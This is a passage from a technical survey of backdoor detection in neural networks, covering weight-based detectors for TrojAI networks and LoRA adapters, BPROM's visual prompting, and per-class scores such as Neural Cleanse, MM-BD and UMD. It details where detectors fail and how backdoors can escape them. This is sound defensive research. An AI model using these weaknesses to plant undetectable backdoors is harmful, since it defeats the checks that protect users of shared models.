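Two networks trained from different random starts can learn the same feature in different hidden neurons. The weight at position 5,000 then has a different role in each network, so a coefficient learned for that position is useless. Sorting each tensor's weights removes this dependence on position. For example, (0.9, −0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9, −0.2) both become (−0.2, 0.1, 0.9). Each position in the sorted tensor represents a quantile of its values, much as in TABDet's summaries.

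Huster and colleagues tested sorting on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition whose organisers trained all the networks from random starts, and on the fine-tuned networks of TrojAI round 11:

| Networks | Start | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five-layer network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
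| GTSRB, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helps greatly when networks start from random weights, but it seems to hurt when they start from the same pretrained weights, probably because their neurons are already aligned and sorting discards the information in their positions. How much it hurts is uncertain, since the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the round 11 leaderboard. A defender who doesn't know how a suspect model was initialized would be safer with sorting.

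Sorting the weights also helped detectors recognize backdoors with a different trigger. On Fashion MNIST, a detector trained on networks with a checkerboard trigger and tested on networks with a watermark trigger, or the reverse, had AUCs between 0.83 and 1.00. With unsorted weights, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.63. All these networks had the same ten classes.

Huster and colleagues could also have used the challenge networks to test transfer between label sets. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks have the same architecture, and there are 250 labelled networks for each. The researchers could have dropped the last layer, trained a detector on the 10-class networks and tested it on the 100-class ones, but they report only results from training and testing within each dataset.

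### Nine classifiers for round 9

Round 9 is *nlp-summary-jan2022*, the collection that Lyu and colleagues used for TABDet. Huster and colleagues trained nine classifiers, one for each combination of its three tasks and three architectures, so each classifier had about 23 networks to train on. Some classifiers worked, but many did poorly.

A rough calculation shows why 23 networks are too few. Suppose 11 of them have backdoors and 12 are clean, and consider a weight that has nothing to do with backdoors. The chance that its values in the backdoored networks are all higher than its values in the clean ones, or all lower, is 2 in 1,352,078. If weights varied independently, about 150 of the weights in a network with 100 million would therefore separate the training networks perfectly by luck. With 25 networks of each kind, the expected number is practically zero. This fits Huster and colleagues'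 experience that the method generally needs about 50 training networks.

Adding the 630 networks from the round's test set to the training data gave each classifier about 93 networks to train on. All nine classifiers then reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on a further set of networks, averaging 0.77. TABDet reached an AUC of 0.94 with a single detector trained on only the original 210 networks, but it was tested on a different set of networks.

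Huster and colleagues could have combined the tasks, because RoBERTa networks for sentiment, named entities and question answering all have the same body. Dropping the output layers would have left three classifiers with about 70 networks each. They could then have trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third to see whether the detector transfers. They don't report trying either.

### Histograms of weights and eigenvalues

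SRI's detector describes each layer with 100-bin histograms of its weights and eigenvalues, and a symmetric network combines the layers without regard to their order. Because the number of bins is fixed, the detector can keep the last layer however many classes a network has. Unlike the linear classifier, it also accepts networks with different numbers of layers.

The histograms were less accurate than the linear classifier on round 11, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.99. SRI's team suggested that layers may not be interchangeable and that histograms may discard too much information. The results on round 12 support the second explanation. When the team replaced the histograms with the raw weights of the fully connected layers, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.80. They could do this only because the malware detectors in that round were small.

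Even in the last layer, a histogram of the weights may preserve little evidence of a backdoor when there are many classes. If the backdoor mainly changes the weights for its target class, it affects 20% of the last layer's weights in a 5-class network but only 1% in a 100-class network.

### What dropping the last layer costs

The last layer is small, but it may hold some of the clearest evidence of a backdoor. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) found in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* that the target class's weights in this layer have an unusually high average, which alone was enough to detect 98% of the backdoored networks with one kind of trigger. A detector that drops the layer cannot use this evidence.

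Huster and colleagues don't compare results with and without the last layer, so it is hard to say how much accuracy the detector loses by leaving it out. Backdoors also leave traces in other layers. Detectors for fine-tuning adapters often examine only the attention layers of a language model, and several of them distinguish clean from backdoored adapters almost perfectly on familiar attacks. The loss is probably largest when the defender has few training networks, since a simple, strong signal in a known place takes fewer examples to learn than a faint pattern spread over millions of weights.

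A defender can keep some information from the layer by averaging the weights for each class and summarising the averages with a symmetric function, which works for any label set. Adding a few such summaries to the 1,000 selected weights would take little compute, but the summaries would need their own correction for the number of classes.

### Fitting a new label set is not the same as working on it

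Dropping a network's last layer lets the detector run on it whatever its label set. But the task affects every layer, because a network that sorts traffic signs needs different features from one that sorts welding defects. Subtracting the reference model therefore leaves the combined effect of learning the task and learning the backdoor.

Suppose fine-tuning on traffic signs moves one selected weight by 0.2 in clean networks and by 0.6 in backdoored ones, and the detector learns to flag changes above 0.4. If fine-tuning on welding defects moves the same weight by 0.7 in clean networks and 1.1 in backdoored ones, the detector flags both groups. The AUC on the welding networks alone would still be 1.0, because the weight still changes more in the backdoored networks than in the clean ones. The defender could fix the detector by choosing a new threshold, but would need some welding networks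 known to be clean. A new threshold won't help if the backdoor affects different weights in the two tasks.

The number of classes may also affect how hard a backdoor is to detect. Reese and colleagues argue that an easy task leaves a large network with spare capacity, where a backdoor can spread out and blend in with the noise, whereas a hard task uses up that capacity. If so, a network with two easy classes would be harder to check than the same architecture with a hundred. The unsorted results for ResNet-18, 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on CIFAR-100, fit this idea, but one pair of datasets is weak support. The evidence from larger networks is also ambiguous, because they give the detector more features and it therefore needs more training examples.

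### Adapters for language models

Recent weight-based detectors mostly inspect adapters, small files that change how a large language model behaves. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The rank is the number of columns in B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 needs 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

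Adapters can remove the size problem. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) turns classification into text generation, so the model answers "Sports" or "World" in words and needs no output layer with one logit per class. Adapters trained to sort film reviews into two classes, sort news stories into four, or answer open-ended questions then have the same shape. If a fixed shape were enough for transfer, a detector trained on adapters for one of these tasks should work on adapters for the others.

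There is evidence that reading the weights isn't enough to make a detector transfer between models, even when the labels stay the same. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that label a prompt as an attack or as harmless. One statistic, the variation in the size of the update across the model's modules, separated backdoored from clean adapters with an AUC of 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, its AUC was 0.65. That figure is rough because the larger model had only four clean adapters, but no other single statistic of the same type exceeded 0.70 there.

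Lelle also varied the rank. The AUC was 1.00 at ranks 8, 16 and 32, yet the threshold from rank 16 caught no backdoors at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. This is the same kind of failure as in the welding example, and the AUCs alone don't show it.

Sun and colleagues' detector takes an adapter's full weight updates as input, about a billion numbers for a 7-billion-weight Llama model. With a separate classifier for each dataset and attack, its AUC was at least 0.98, and about 100 training adapters were enough on one dataset. A classifier trained on LoRA adapters also worked on three close variants of LoRA. On a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, the AUC was 0.00, so every backdoored adapter scored below every clean one. The triggers in those AdaLoRA adapters worked only 11% of the time, which may have contributed to the failure. But the weights of backdoored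 and clean AdaLoRA adapters still differed enough for a classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters to separate them perfectly.

Other detectors use only a few numbers per adapter. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computed 20 statistics from one layer and reported 100% accuracy on three model families. It trained a separate detector for each family, and its four test tasks were among its eight training tasks. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) later ran a five-statistic version on Sun and colleagues' adapters and found that it performed close to chance. This version did badly even on attacks from its training set, so unfamiliar attacks were not the only problem.

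Pitzalis and colleagues came closest to testing across label sets with their detector, Z-PEFT. It summarises the singular values of the update separately for each attention head, a subunit of an attention layer, and feeds the summaries to a logistic regression. A single detector trained on news, film-review, question-answering and toxic-text adapters had an AUC of 0.999 on new adapters of the same kinds, which is strong evidence that joint training works across label sets.

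The paper also calls its tests "zero-shot" and counts a new dataset as an unseen task, but its experiments leave out only an attack, a rank or a type of adapter. With one of the four news attacks left out, the AUC was between 0.88 and 1.00, but the detector had still trained on other news adapters. The AUC fell to 0.64 for an unfamiliar attack on a text-generation dataset and to 0.26 for AdaLoRA.

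Sun and colleagues' collection has the adapters needed to test a detector on an unseen label set. It includes film-review adapters with two labels and news adapters with four. Both groups use the same base model and the same four attack methods, with 250 clean adapters per dataset and 250 backdoored ones per attack. Training the detector on the film-review adapters and testing it on the news adapters would change the label set and the texts but not the attack methods.

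## Adapting the suspect model to a common task

A defender can also make suspect models comparable before collecting any evidence, by having them all do the same task. If a traffic-sign network and a digit network can both sort photographs of animals and vehicles, the defender can compare how they do it. Defenders do this with visual prompting, and the main detector built on it is BPROM, by Huang and colleagues. BPROM has worked on networks with 10 to 1,000 classes. However, it needs new shadow models for each label set, because its meta-classifier uses the network's original outputs rather than the common task's classes.

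### Visual prompting and model reprogramming

Visual prompting reuses a trained classifier for a new task without changing its weights. The user shrinks each new image, surrounds it with a border of coloured pixels and feeds the result to the classifier. The border is the same for every image, and the user tunes its colours until the classifier's outputs separate the new classes as well as possible. For a network that takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, the user might shrink photographs to 24 by 24, which leaves a border of 448 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the user can adjust 1,344 numbers.

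The network still outputs its old classes, so the user needs a rule for converting them. Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, write the prompted classifier as

prediction = h(f(g(x)))

where g transforms the image x (here, by adding the border), f is the unchanged network and h maps its classes to the new ones.

The mapping h can be quite arbitrary. *Model Reprogramming* (2022) describes using a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to diagnose autism from brain data. The outputs "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" can all count as autism, and another group can count as no autism. Other mappings depend on how the network responds to the new images. According to *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026), some pair each new class with an old class that the network often predicts for images of the new class, some update the pairs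 while tuning the border, and some estimate a probability for every combination of old and new class.

Visual prompting is one kind of model reprogramming, which also works on other types of input. *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) turned sentences into images, with one coloured patch per word. Given these images, a network trained on ImageNet sorted Wikipedia abstracts into 14 categories with 96% accuracy. The paper studied reprogramming as an attack, since somebody could, for example, use a company's online image classifier to solve captchas.

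### How BPROM works

BPROM uses visual prompting to inspect a network that the defender can only query:

1. The defender collects a small clean dataset for the suspect model's own task. Huang and colleagues used 1% to 10% of the test set, which is 100 to 1,000 images for CIFAR-10.
2. The defender trains shadow models on these images, typically ten clean ones and ten with a sticker backdoor like the one in *BadNets*.
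3. For each shadow model, the defender learns a border that adapts it to STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks.
4. The defender runs a fixed random selection of STL-10 test photographs through every prompted shadow model and joins the resulting probabilities into one vector per model.
5. The defender trains a random forest to tell the clean models' vectors from the backdoored ones.
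6. The defender learns a border for the suspect model, runs the same photographs through it and gives the vector to the forest.

The last step is harder than the third because the defender doesn't have the suspect model's weights and so cannot calculate how each pixel affects the error. The defender instead uses gradient-free optimisation, which means trying many slightly different borders, keeping those that give better predictions, and varying them again. This can take many queries. Trying 1,000 borders on 100 photographs each would take 100,000 queries, whereas MNTD sends every suspect model the same ten.

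With 20 ResNet-18 shadow models, the preparation took 4.8 hours. With the smaller MobileNetV2 architecture it took 2.4 hours.

### Class subspace inconsistency

A prompted network can tell cats from trucks only if the border moves cat photographs into the region of one old class and truck photographs into the region of another. Huang and colleagues call these regions class subspaces. They argue that poisoned training data distort these subspaces so that the old and new classes no longer line up, which they call class subspace inconsistency. This is plausible because the target class's region has to include triggered images from the other classes and may also include other unfamiliar images.

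Here is an invented example with a three-class sign network, whose backdoor has "speed limit" as its target class:

| Prompted photographs | Clean: stop, speed limit, warning | Backdoored: stop, speed limit, warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cats | 40, 0, 60 | 20, 50, 30 |
| 100 trucks | 30, 70, 0 | 10, 90, 0 |

The best mapping for both networks counts "speed limit" as truck and the other two outputs as cat. With this mapping, the clean network classifies 170 of the 200 photographs correctly, but the backdoored one only 140. No other mapping of the predicted classes would do better for the backdoored network, because it gives half of the cats the same output as most of the trucks. Ye and colleagues prove that, in general, relabelling cannot separate images from different new classes if the network gives them the same old label.

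The experimental evidence for the theory comes from prompting backdoored networks to classify STL-10. For CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell from 0.33 with one target class to 0.24 with two and 0.23 with three. It also fell as the attack became more intrusive. With the Blend attack, which overlays a faint pattern on the image, the accuracies were:

| Attack setting | CIFAR-10 networks | GTSRB networks |
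|---|---|---|
| Trigger of 4 × 4 pixels | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Trigger of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Trigger of 16 × 16 pixels | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 5% of training images poisoned | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 10% poisoned | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 20% poisoned | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The trend is consistent, but these comparisons are all between backdoored networks, so they don't show how much higher a clean network's accuracy would be. The theory also doesn't easily explain the results for all-to-all attacks. These attacks make every class a target, so they should be easy to detect if accuracy falls as the number of target classes rises, but Huang and colleagues report that BPROM detects them poorly. They suggest that the attacker has more control over the distortion in this case.

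Another result raises doubts about what BPROM detects. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the trigger was so small that the attack succeeded only 1.6% of the time, but BPROM still separated those networks from clean ones with an AUC of 1.00. The networks hardly had a working backdoor, so BPROM may have detected the effects of training on poisoned data, which would fit the theory.

### Detection results

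Huang and colleagues tested BPROM on 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks. The shadow models had only sticker backdoors, but the suspect models also had overlays, slight warping of the image and triggers that change from one image to the next. The table gives average AUCs for ResNet-18 networks:

| Suspect models | Classes | Attacks | BPROM | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
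| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4 | 0.96 | not tested |

The detector MM-BD inspects whole networks without using shadow models. Most of the other baselines flag individual inputs or training images, so their AUCs don't measure how well they detect backdoored networks. The best of these on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB looks for unusual frequencies in images, and its average AUC was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on GTSRB.

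BPROM needs few shadow models. With 20, the AUC was 1.00 in all four combinations of dataset and attack that Huang and colleagues tried. With ten, it was between 0.85 and 0.99. With one clean and one backdoored shadow model, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.97, which is surprisingly good for a classifier with two training examples. The shadow models' architecture also seems to matter little. A forest trained on ResNet-18 networks had an AUC of 1.00 on MobileNetV2 networks for three attacks.

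The perfect scores may be fragile, though. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the Blend attack poisoned 0.3% of the training images and the AUC was 1.00. In a separate experiment that varied the poisoning rate, the AUC for the same attack was only 0.61 at 5% poisoning, 0.93 at 10% and 1.00 at 20%. This trend fits the theory, since less poisoning should cause less distortion, but by the same reasoning the networks with 0.3% poisoning should have been the hardest to detect. The two experiments may have used different settings.

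The choice of common task can also matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced STL-10 with SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, BPROM's average AUC stayed at 0.995 or above on CIFAR-10 networks but fell to 0.90 on GTSRB networks. For the warping attack on GTSRB, the AUC was only 0.50.

### The forest still depends on the label set

All the suspect models classify the same STL-10 photographs, but a single forest would not work for all of them. For each photograph, the vectors contain one probability for each of the suspect model's own classes, so they depend on the number and order of the classes, as MNTD's feature vector does.

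A defender with ten label sets would therefore need ten forests, each with its own shadow models and clean images. For ResNet-18, preparation would take about 48 hours instead of 4.8.

Huang and colleagues present the CIFAR-100 result as evidence that BPROM can handle different numbers of classes in the suspect model's task and the common task. It is good evidence for that, as are the GTSRB results, since GTSRB has 43 classes and the common task, STL-10, has ten. But the CIFAR-100 shadow models had the same 100 classes as the suspect models, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to an unseen label set.

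### Using only the prompted accuracy

The simplest way to remove the dependence on vector length and class order is to discard the vectors and keep only the prompted model's accuracy on STL-10. Each network then has a single score, and a defender could flag those below a threshold.

However, the normal accuracy depends on what the network originally learned. Nine of STL-10's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10, so a CIFAR-10 network already has useful features for the task, while a network trained on GTSRB's traffic signs is unlikely to have learned features for recognizing horses. In the table of Blend attacks, every backdoored CIFAR-10 network scored higher than every backdoored GTSRB network. Catching all the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks would require a threshold above 0.53. To pass, a clean GTSRB network would then need more than twice the accuracy of the best backdoored GTSRB network.

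The defender could find the normal accuracy for each task by training a few clean shadow models and prompting them. The defender would not have to plant backdoors, but would again need clean data for every label set. Backdoored networks also do not always have low accuracy. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) made backdoored networks whose prompted accuracy often matched or exceeded that of clean ones.

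### Mapping the outputs to the common classes

A more promising change would be to apply a mapping h before the forest. For each photograph, h would turn the suspect model's 10, 43 or 100 probabilities into ten scores, one per STL-10 class. The vector would then have the same length for every network, and each position would have the same meaning, which padding and sorting don't achieve. For example, the 25th number would always be the score for the fifth STL-10 class on the third photograph, whatever the suspect model's classes were and however its developer had numbered them.

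The values could still differ between tasks, as prompted accuracy does, so the defender could train the forest on shadow models from several label sets. The training data would then include the variation among clean networks.

The mapping can also cause low accuracy by itself. Ye and colleagues took networks that recognise upright handwritten digits and reprogrammed them to tell odd digits from even ones in images turned by 90 degrees. When they could choose the best rotation and any mapping from digits to "odd" and "even", the error rate was about 1%. When the mapping for the same networks could only split the digits at a single cut-off, such as 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, the error rate was 34% to 36%, even with 3,200 training images.

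In an artificial task, Ye and colleagues also built two prompted classifiers that both had a 20% error rate, when the lowest possible was 10%. One had merged classes that should have stayed separate, and the other had too restrictive a mapping. A defender who looked for backdoors using accuracy alone could therefore mistake a poor mapping for a distorted class region.

A very flexible mapping has the opposite risk, because it might undo the damage that the forest is supposed to detect. If a backdoor raises the target class's probability by a similar amount on all the photographs, a linear mapping can learn to subtract that amount, which would make the prompted network look normal.

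The transformation and the mapping might solve the common task with little contribution from the network. Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed a vision transformer with random, untrained weights to classify film reviews, and it did better than the pretrained version. But when they used ResNet-50 on the Wikipedia abstracts, accuracy fell from 96% with pretrained weights to 30% with random ones. The defender needs a common task on which performance depends mostly on the suspect model, since otherwise the results would reveal little about that model. The defender could check this with little compute by comparing clean shadow models with untrained networks.

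Nobody seems to have tested a BPROM-style detector with such a mapping on a label set absent from its training. *REFINE* (2025) combines a trainable image transformation with an output mapping, but uses them to defend a backdoored network during use rather than to detect backdoors. A first test could use Huang and colleagues' networks, mapping all the outputs to STL-10's classes, training the forest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 shadow models, and testing it on GTSRB networks.

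### When the suspect model has fewer classes

Researchers who work on reprogramming usually assume that the new task has no more classes than the old one, and *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting* (2024) includes this assumption in its definition of the problem. Huang and colleagues' suspect models all meet this condition, since STL-10 has ten classes and each model has at least ten. Many networks that a defender might have to check have fewer than ten, including NIST's five-class traffic-sign networks.

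If the mapping uses only the predicted class, a five-class network can produce at most five different answers. If the ten STL-10 classes are equally common, its accuracy cannot exceed 50%, and a two-class network's cannot exceed 20%. Guessing gives 10%, which leaves little room for a backdoor to lower the accuracy.

Using all the probabilities avoids this limit. Neekhara and colleagues multiply the vector of old probabilities p by a trained matrix Θ,

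new scores = Θp

where Θ has one row per new class and one column per old class. For a five-class network and STL-10, Θ has 50 weights. Even a two-class network can then produce ten different answers, depending on whether its first probability is, for example, 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25. But the border would have to arrange all ten kinds of photograph along that one scale, which is likely to be difficult.

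To test the method, Neekhara and colleagues hid most of the outputs of their ImageNet networks and reprogrammed the networks to sort Wikipedia abstracts into 14 categories. ResNet-50 was 97% accurate with ten visible outputs and 83% accurate with three. The vision transformer was 96% accurate with three. These results are encouraging, but probably too optimistic for suspect models trained on few classes. The ImageNet networks had learned to distinguish 1,000 classes, and hiding outputs doesn't remove what they learned. A network trained on only three classes may not have learned features that can separate 14.

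The defender could instead choose a smaller common task, such as telling birds from trucks. Any network with at least two classes could do this with a simple mapping, and a smaller task should need less tuning. But with only two new classes, many distortions of a 43-class network would look the same, so the forest would probably get less evidence.

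## Scoring each class without a trained detector

Learned detectors compare the suspect model with other networks. A defender can instead compare the model's own classes by scoring each one and checking whether any stands out, as a backdoor's target class often does. This requires no shadow models and works with label sets of almost any size. Renumbering the classes only reorders the scores. The number of classes still affects how often the test raises a false alarm, how long it takes and whether it can work.

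### Neural Cleanse: the smallest trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, look for the shortcut that a backdoor opens into its target class. Moving every image into an ordinary class should take a much larger change than a small sticker. For each class t, the defender searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

L(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ · Σ m

over a set of clean images x. L is the cross-entropy for class t, and Σ m, the sum of the mask's values, measures the trigger's size. The search adjusts the weight λ so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the images to class t.

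The defender then looks for an unusually small trigger. If s is the size for one class, its anomaly index is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The detector flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. With sizes of 55, 60, 65, 70 and 15, the median is 60 and the MAD is 5, so the last class has an index of 6.1.

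Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks with between 10 and 2,622 classes. All six had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had an index below 2. The method needs white-box access and correctly labelled clean images.

### MM-BD: the largest margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, do without images and make no assumption about the trigger's appearance. For each class c, they search for the input that maximises the margin

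g_c(x) − max g_k(x), over all k ≠ c

where g_c is the logit for class c. The search starts from 30 images of random noise and keeps the largest margin it finds. Because the same trigger recurs in all the poisoned training images, the network overfits to it, which raises the target's logit and lowers the others.

A linear network shows why the margin grows. Suppose the network classifies every training image with a margin of at least τ. A clean image x from class s then satisfies (w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ, where w_s and w_t are the weights for classes s and t. After the attacker adds the trigger v and relabels the image as t, it satisfies (w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ. Adding the two inequalities gives (w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ, so the trigger alone raises the score of class t relative to class s by at least twice the minimum margin.

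To test the largest margin, r_max, the defender fits a gamma distribution to the other K − 1 margins. If H is the probability that this distribution gives to values below r_max, then

p = 1 − H^(K − 1)

and the detector flags the network if p is below 0.05. On CIFAR-10, it found 90% to 100% of backdoors that worked on images from every other class, and 77% to 90% of those that worked on only one.

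### Average weights in the last layer

The cheapest score needs neither images nor a search. It is the average of each class's weights in the last layer, which Fields and colleagues found to be unusually high for the target class. Training pushes a class's weights towards the features of images with that label, and in most networks these features are never negative. Only the target class receives images with features from every class, so its weights grow more. The score is

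Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Fields and colleagues detected 98% of backdoors triggered by small coloured polygons, in a collection of 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI networks. With a threshold of 0.38, the false-alarm rate was 3.8%. For backdoors triggered by photo filters, they write that they missed 2% at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but their table lists 16% missed at that rate.

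They also chose the 0.38 threshold by looking at networks they knew to be clean or backdoored. A defender without such networks can use the published tables for this statistic, Dixon's Q. For eight classes, Q must exceed 0.468 for 90% confidence. On the polygon networks, a threshold near that value missed between 4.5% and 8% of backdoors.

### More classes, more false alarms

A clean network with more classes is more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each class has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one across K classes is 1 − 0.99^K, which is 9.6% for 10 classes and 63% for 100.

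Neural Cleanse uses the same threshold for any number of classes. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary classes would have triggers small enough to be flagged, so it would flag 21% of clean 10-class networks and 90% of clean 100-class ones. On a backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, it flagged the target and 23 other classes, close to the 29 this calculation predicts. But it flagged none in the clean version of that network, so real trigger sizes don't follow the normal distribution closely.

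MM-BD corrects for the number of classes through the exponent K − 1. If 1% of ordinary margins would exceed r_max, H is 0.99, and p is 0.09 with 10 classes and 0.63 with 100. Both are too high to flag the network. p falls below 0.05 only if fewer than 0.57% of ordinary margins would exceed r_max with 10 classes, or fewer than 0.05% with 100.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues ran both detectors on clean networks, 30 for each dataset except Tiny-ImageNet, which had ten:

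| Dataset | Classes | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 43% | 13% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 33% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47% | 0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 70% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse's high rates may be partly due to limited data, since it had ten clean images per class for CIFAR-10 and only one per class for the other datasets.

MM-BD's correction works only if the gamma distribution fits the margins, and with 10 classes the defender has only nine margins to fit it to. This probably explains why MM-BD exceeded its intended 5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 but not on the longest label sets. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 removed the false alarms on CIFAR-10, but detection fell from 91% to 82%. For GTSRB, the researchers suspect that uneven class sizes caused the false alarms. A network trained on far more images of one class can become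 overconfident about it, which produces a large margin without a backdoor.

### With two classes, nothing can stand out

Neural Cleanse can never flag a two-class network. Two scores are always equally far from their median, so its index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67, for both classes. Xu and colleagues marked Neural Cleanse as inapplicable to their two-class tasks. Fields and colleagues' Q has the opposite problem, because the gap between the two averages is also their range, so Q is always 1. MM-BD would have to fit a two-parameter gamma distribution to a single margin.

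The index is not much more reliable with three classes. Trigger sizes of 50, 60 and 70 give the smallest trigger an index of 0.67, but sizes of 50, 60 and 61 give it 6.7. The verdict changes because the other two triggers happen to be close in size, although the suspicious trigger is the same size in both cases.

### Several target classes

An all-to-all attack also defeats an outlier test, because every class is a target, leaving no normal classes for comparison. Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that the margins in such networks were still clearly larger than in clean ones, but detecting the attack from this difference requires a threshold from outside the suspect model.

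*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) scores pairs of classes instead. For every source and target class, it searches for a small trigger that makes the network classify source images as the target. It then tests each trigger on the other pairs. If the attacker's trigger makes the network classify stop signs as "speed limit" and speed-limit signs as "warning", the trigger found for one pair should also work on the other. UMD selects a group of pairs whose triggers transfer well within the group and poorly outside it, then checks whether the group's triggers are unusually small compared with the rest.

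UMD's threshold rises with the number of pairs outside the group, N:

θ = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations above the mean. If the group contains one pair per source class, θ is 3.2 for 10 classes and 4.0 for 43 classes.

UMD detected 95% of all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 and 100% on GTSRB, while Neural Cleanse detected 30% and 35%. UMD also wrongly flagged 10% of clean networks on each dataset. It needs 10 to 20 clean images per class, and the number of class pairs it must search grows from 90 with 10 classes to 1,806 with 43.

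### Avoiding a search for every class

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the face-recognition network, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang, Yao and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early, then finishing them only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones for comparison. MM-BD also searches once per class, but its searches are faster. On the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, it took 8 minutes per network, compared with 3.1 hours for Neural Cleanse.

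*Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020) replaces the separate searches with a single search for a trigger that makes the network's outputs on all images as similar as possible, without specifying a target class. Checking ten GTSRB networks took about 2 hours, compared with over 9 for Neural Cleanse.

Harikumar and colleagues then measure how widely the predictions are spread, using the entropy −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to class i. The entropy is 0 if all the images are assigned to one class. Clean GTSRB networks scored at least 4.85 and backdoored ones at most 0.011. The threshold depends slightly on the number of classes. Assuming that a real trigger works at least 99% of the time, it is 0.11 for 10 classes and 0.13 for 43. The score doesn't require an outlier among the classes, so a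 defender could compute it for a network with only two. But they tested only single-target attacks with small square triggers, and a clean two-class network might be easy to push into predicting one class.

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRODO, a detector that also avoids a loop over classes. The defender takes images that don't belong to the network's task, such as heavily distorted photographs, and changes them slightly to make the network as confident as possible in any class. A large average rise in the highest class probability suggests a backdoor. On networks with single-target attacks, TRODO was 91% accurate with a few clean images from the suspect model's task, and 79% accurate with images from Tiny-ImageNet instead.

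TRODO still depends on the number of classes. Its designers assume that a network with K classes initially gives an unfamiliar image a highest probability of about 1/K, so the largest possible rise is 0.99 with 100 classes but only 0.5 with two. They set the size of the changes to the amount needed to raise a clean substitute network's confidence to 0.5. A two-class substitute's confidence is always at least 0.5, so the chosen size would be zero. A substitute with more classes would avoid this, but its scores would have a different range from the suspect model's.

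### A fixed standard instead of an outlier

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a trigger for each target class and judges each result on its own. It flags the network if any trigger succeeds more than 95% of the time. This could work when the network has only two classes or the backdoor has several targets. The method needs only black-box access and a small set of clean images, because the search makes random changes to a trigger and usually keeps those that work better.

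The defender must specify the kinds of trigger to search for, such as patches, overlays or warping. On networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, DeBackdoor had a perfect AUC for overlays on all four datasets and for patches on every dataset except MNIST, where the AUC was 0.9. The MNIST patches could be as large as 10 by 10 pixels in a 28-by-28 image, large enough to change one digit into another, so the search also found successful "triggers" in clean networks. Images from other classes were especially easy to turn into an 8. With a longer label set, the search has more classes where it could find such an accidental weakness.

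The 95% standard may also be too strict. For an attack that adds faint noise tailored to each image, DeBackdoor had an AUC of 1.00 on GTSRB networks with all-to-all backdoors. But the triggers it found had an average success score of 59% on these networks, compared with 10% on clean ones. A defender using the 95% standard would miss many of these backdoored networks, and would need some reference networks to find a better threshold.

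### Compared with learned detectors

Class-scoring methods assume that a backdoor leaves a particular trace, such as a small trigger or a large margin. Learned detectors assume that the shadow models resemble the suspect model, including in their backdoors. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on CIFAR-10, with 30 networks per row. The table shows the share that each detector judged correctly:

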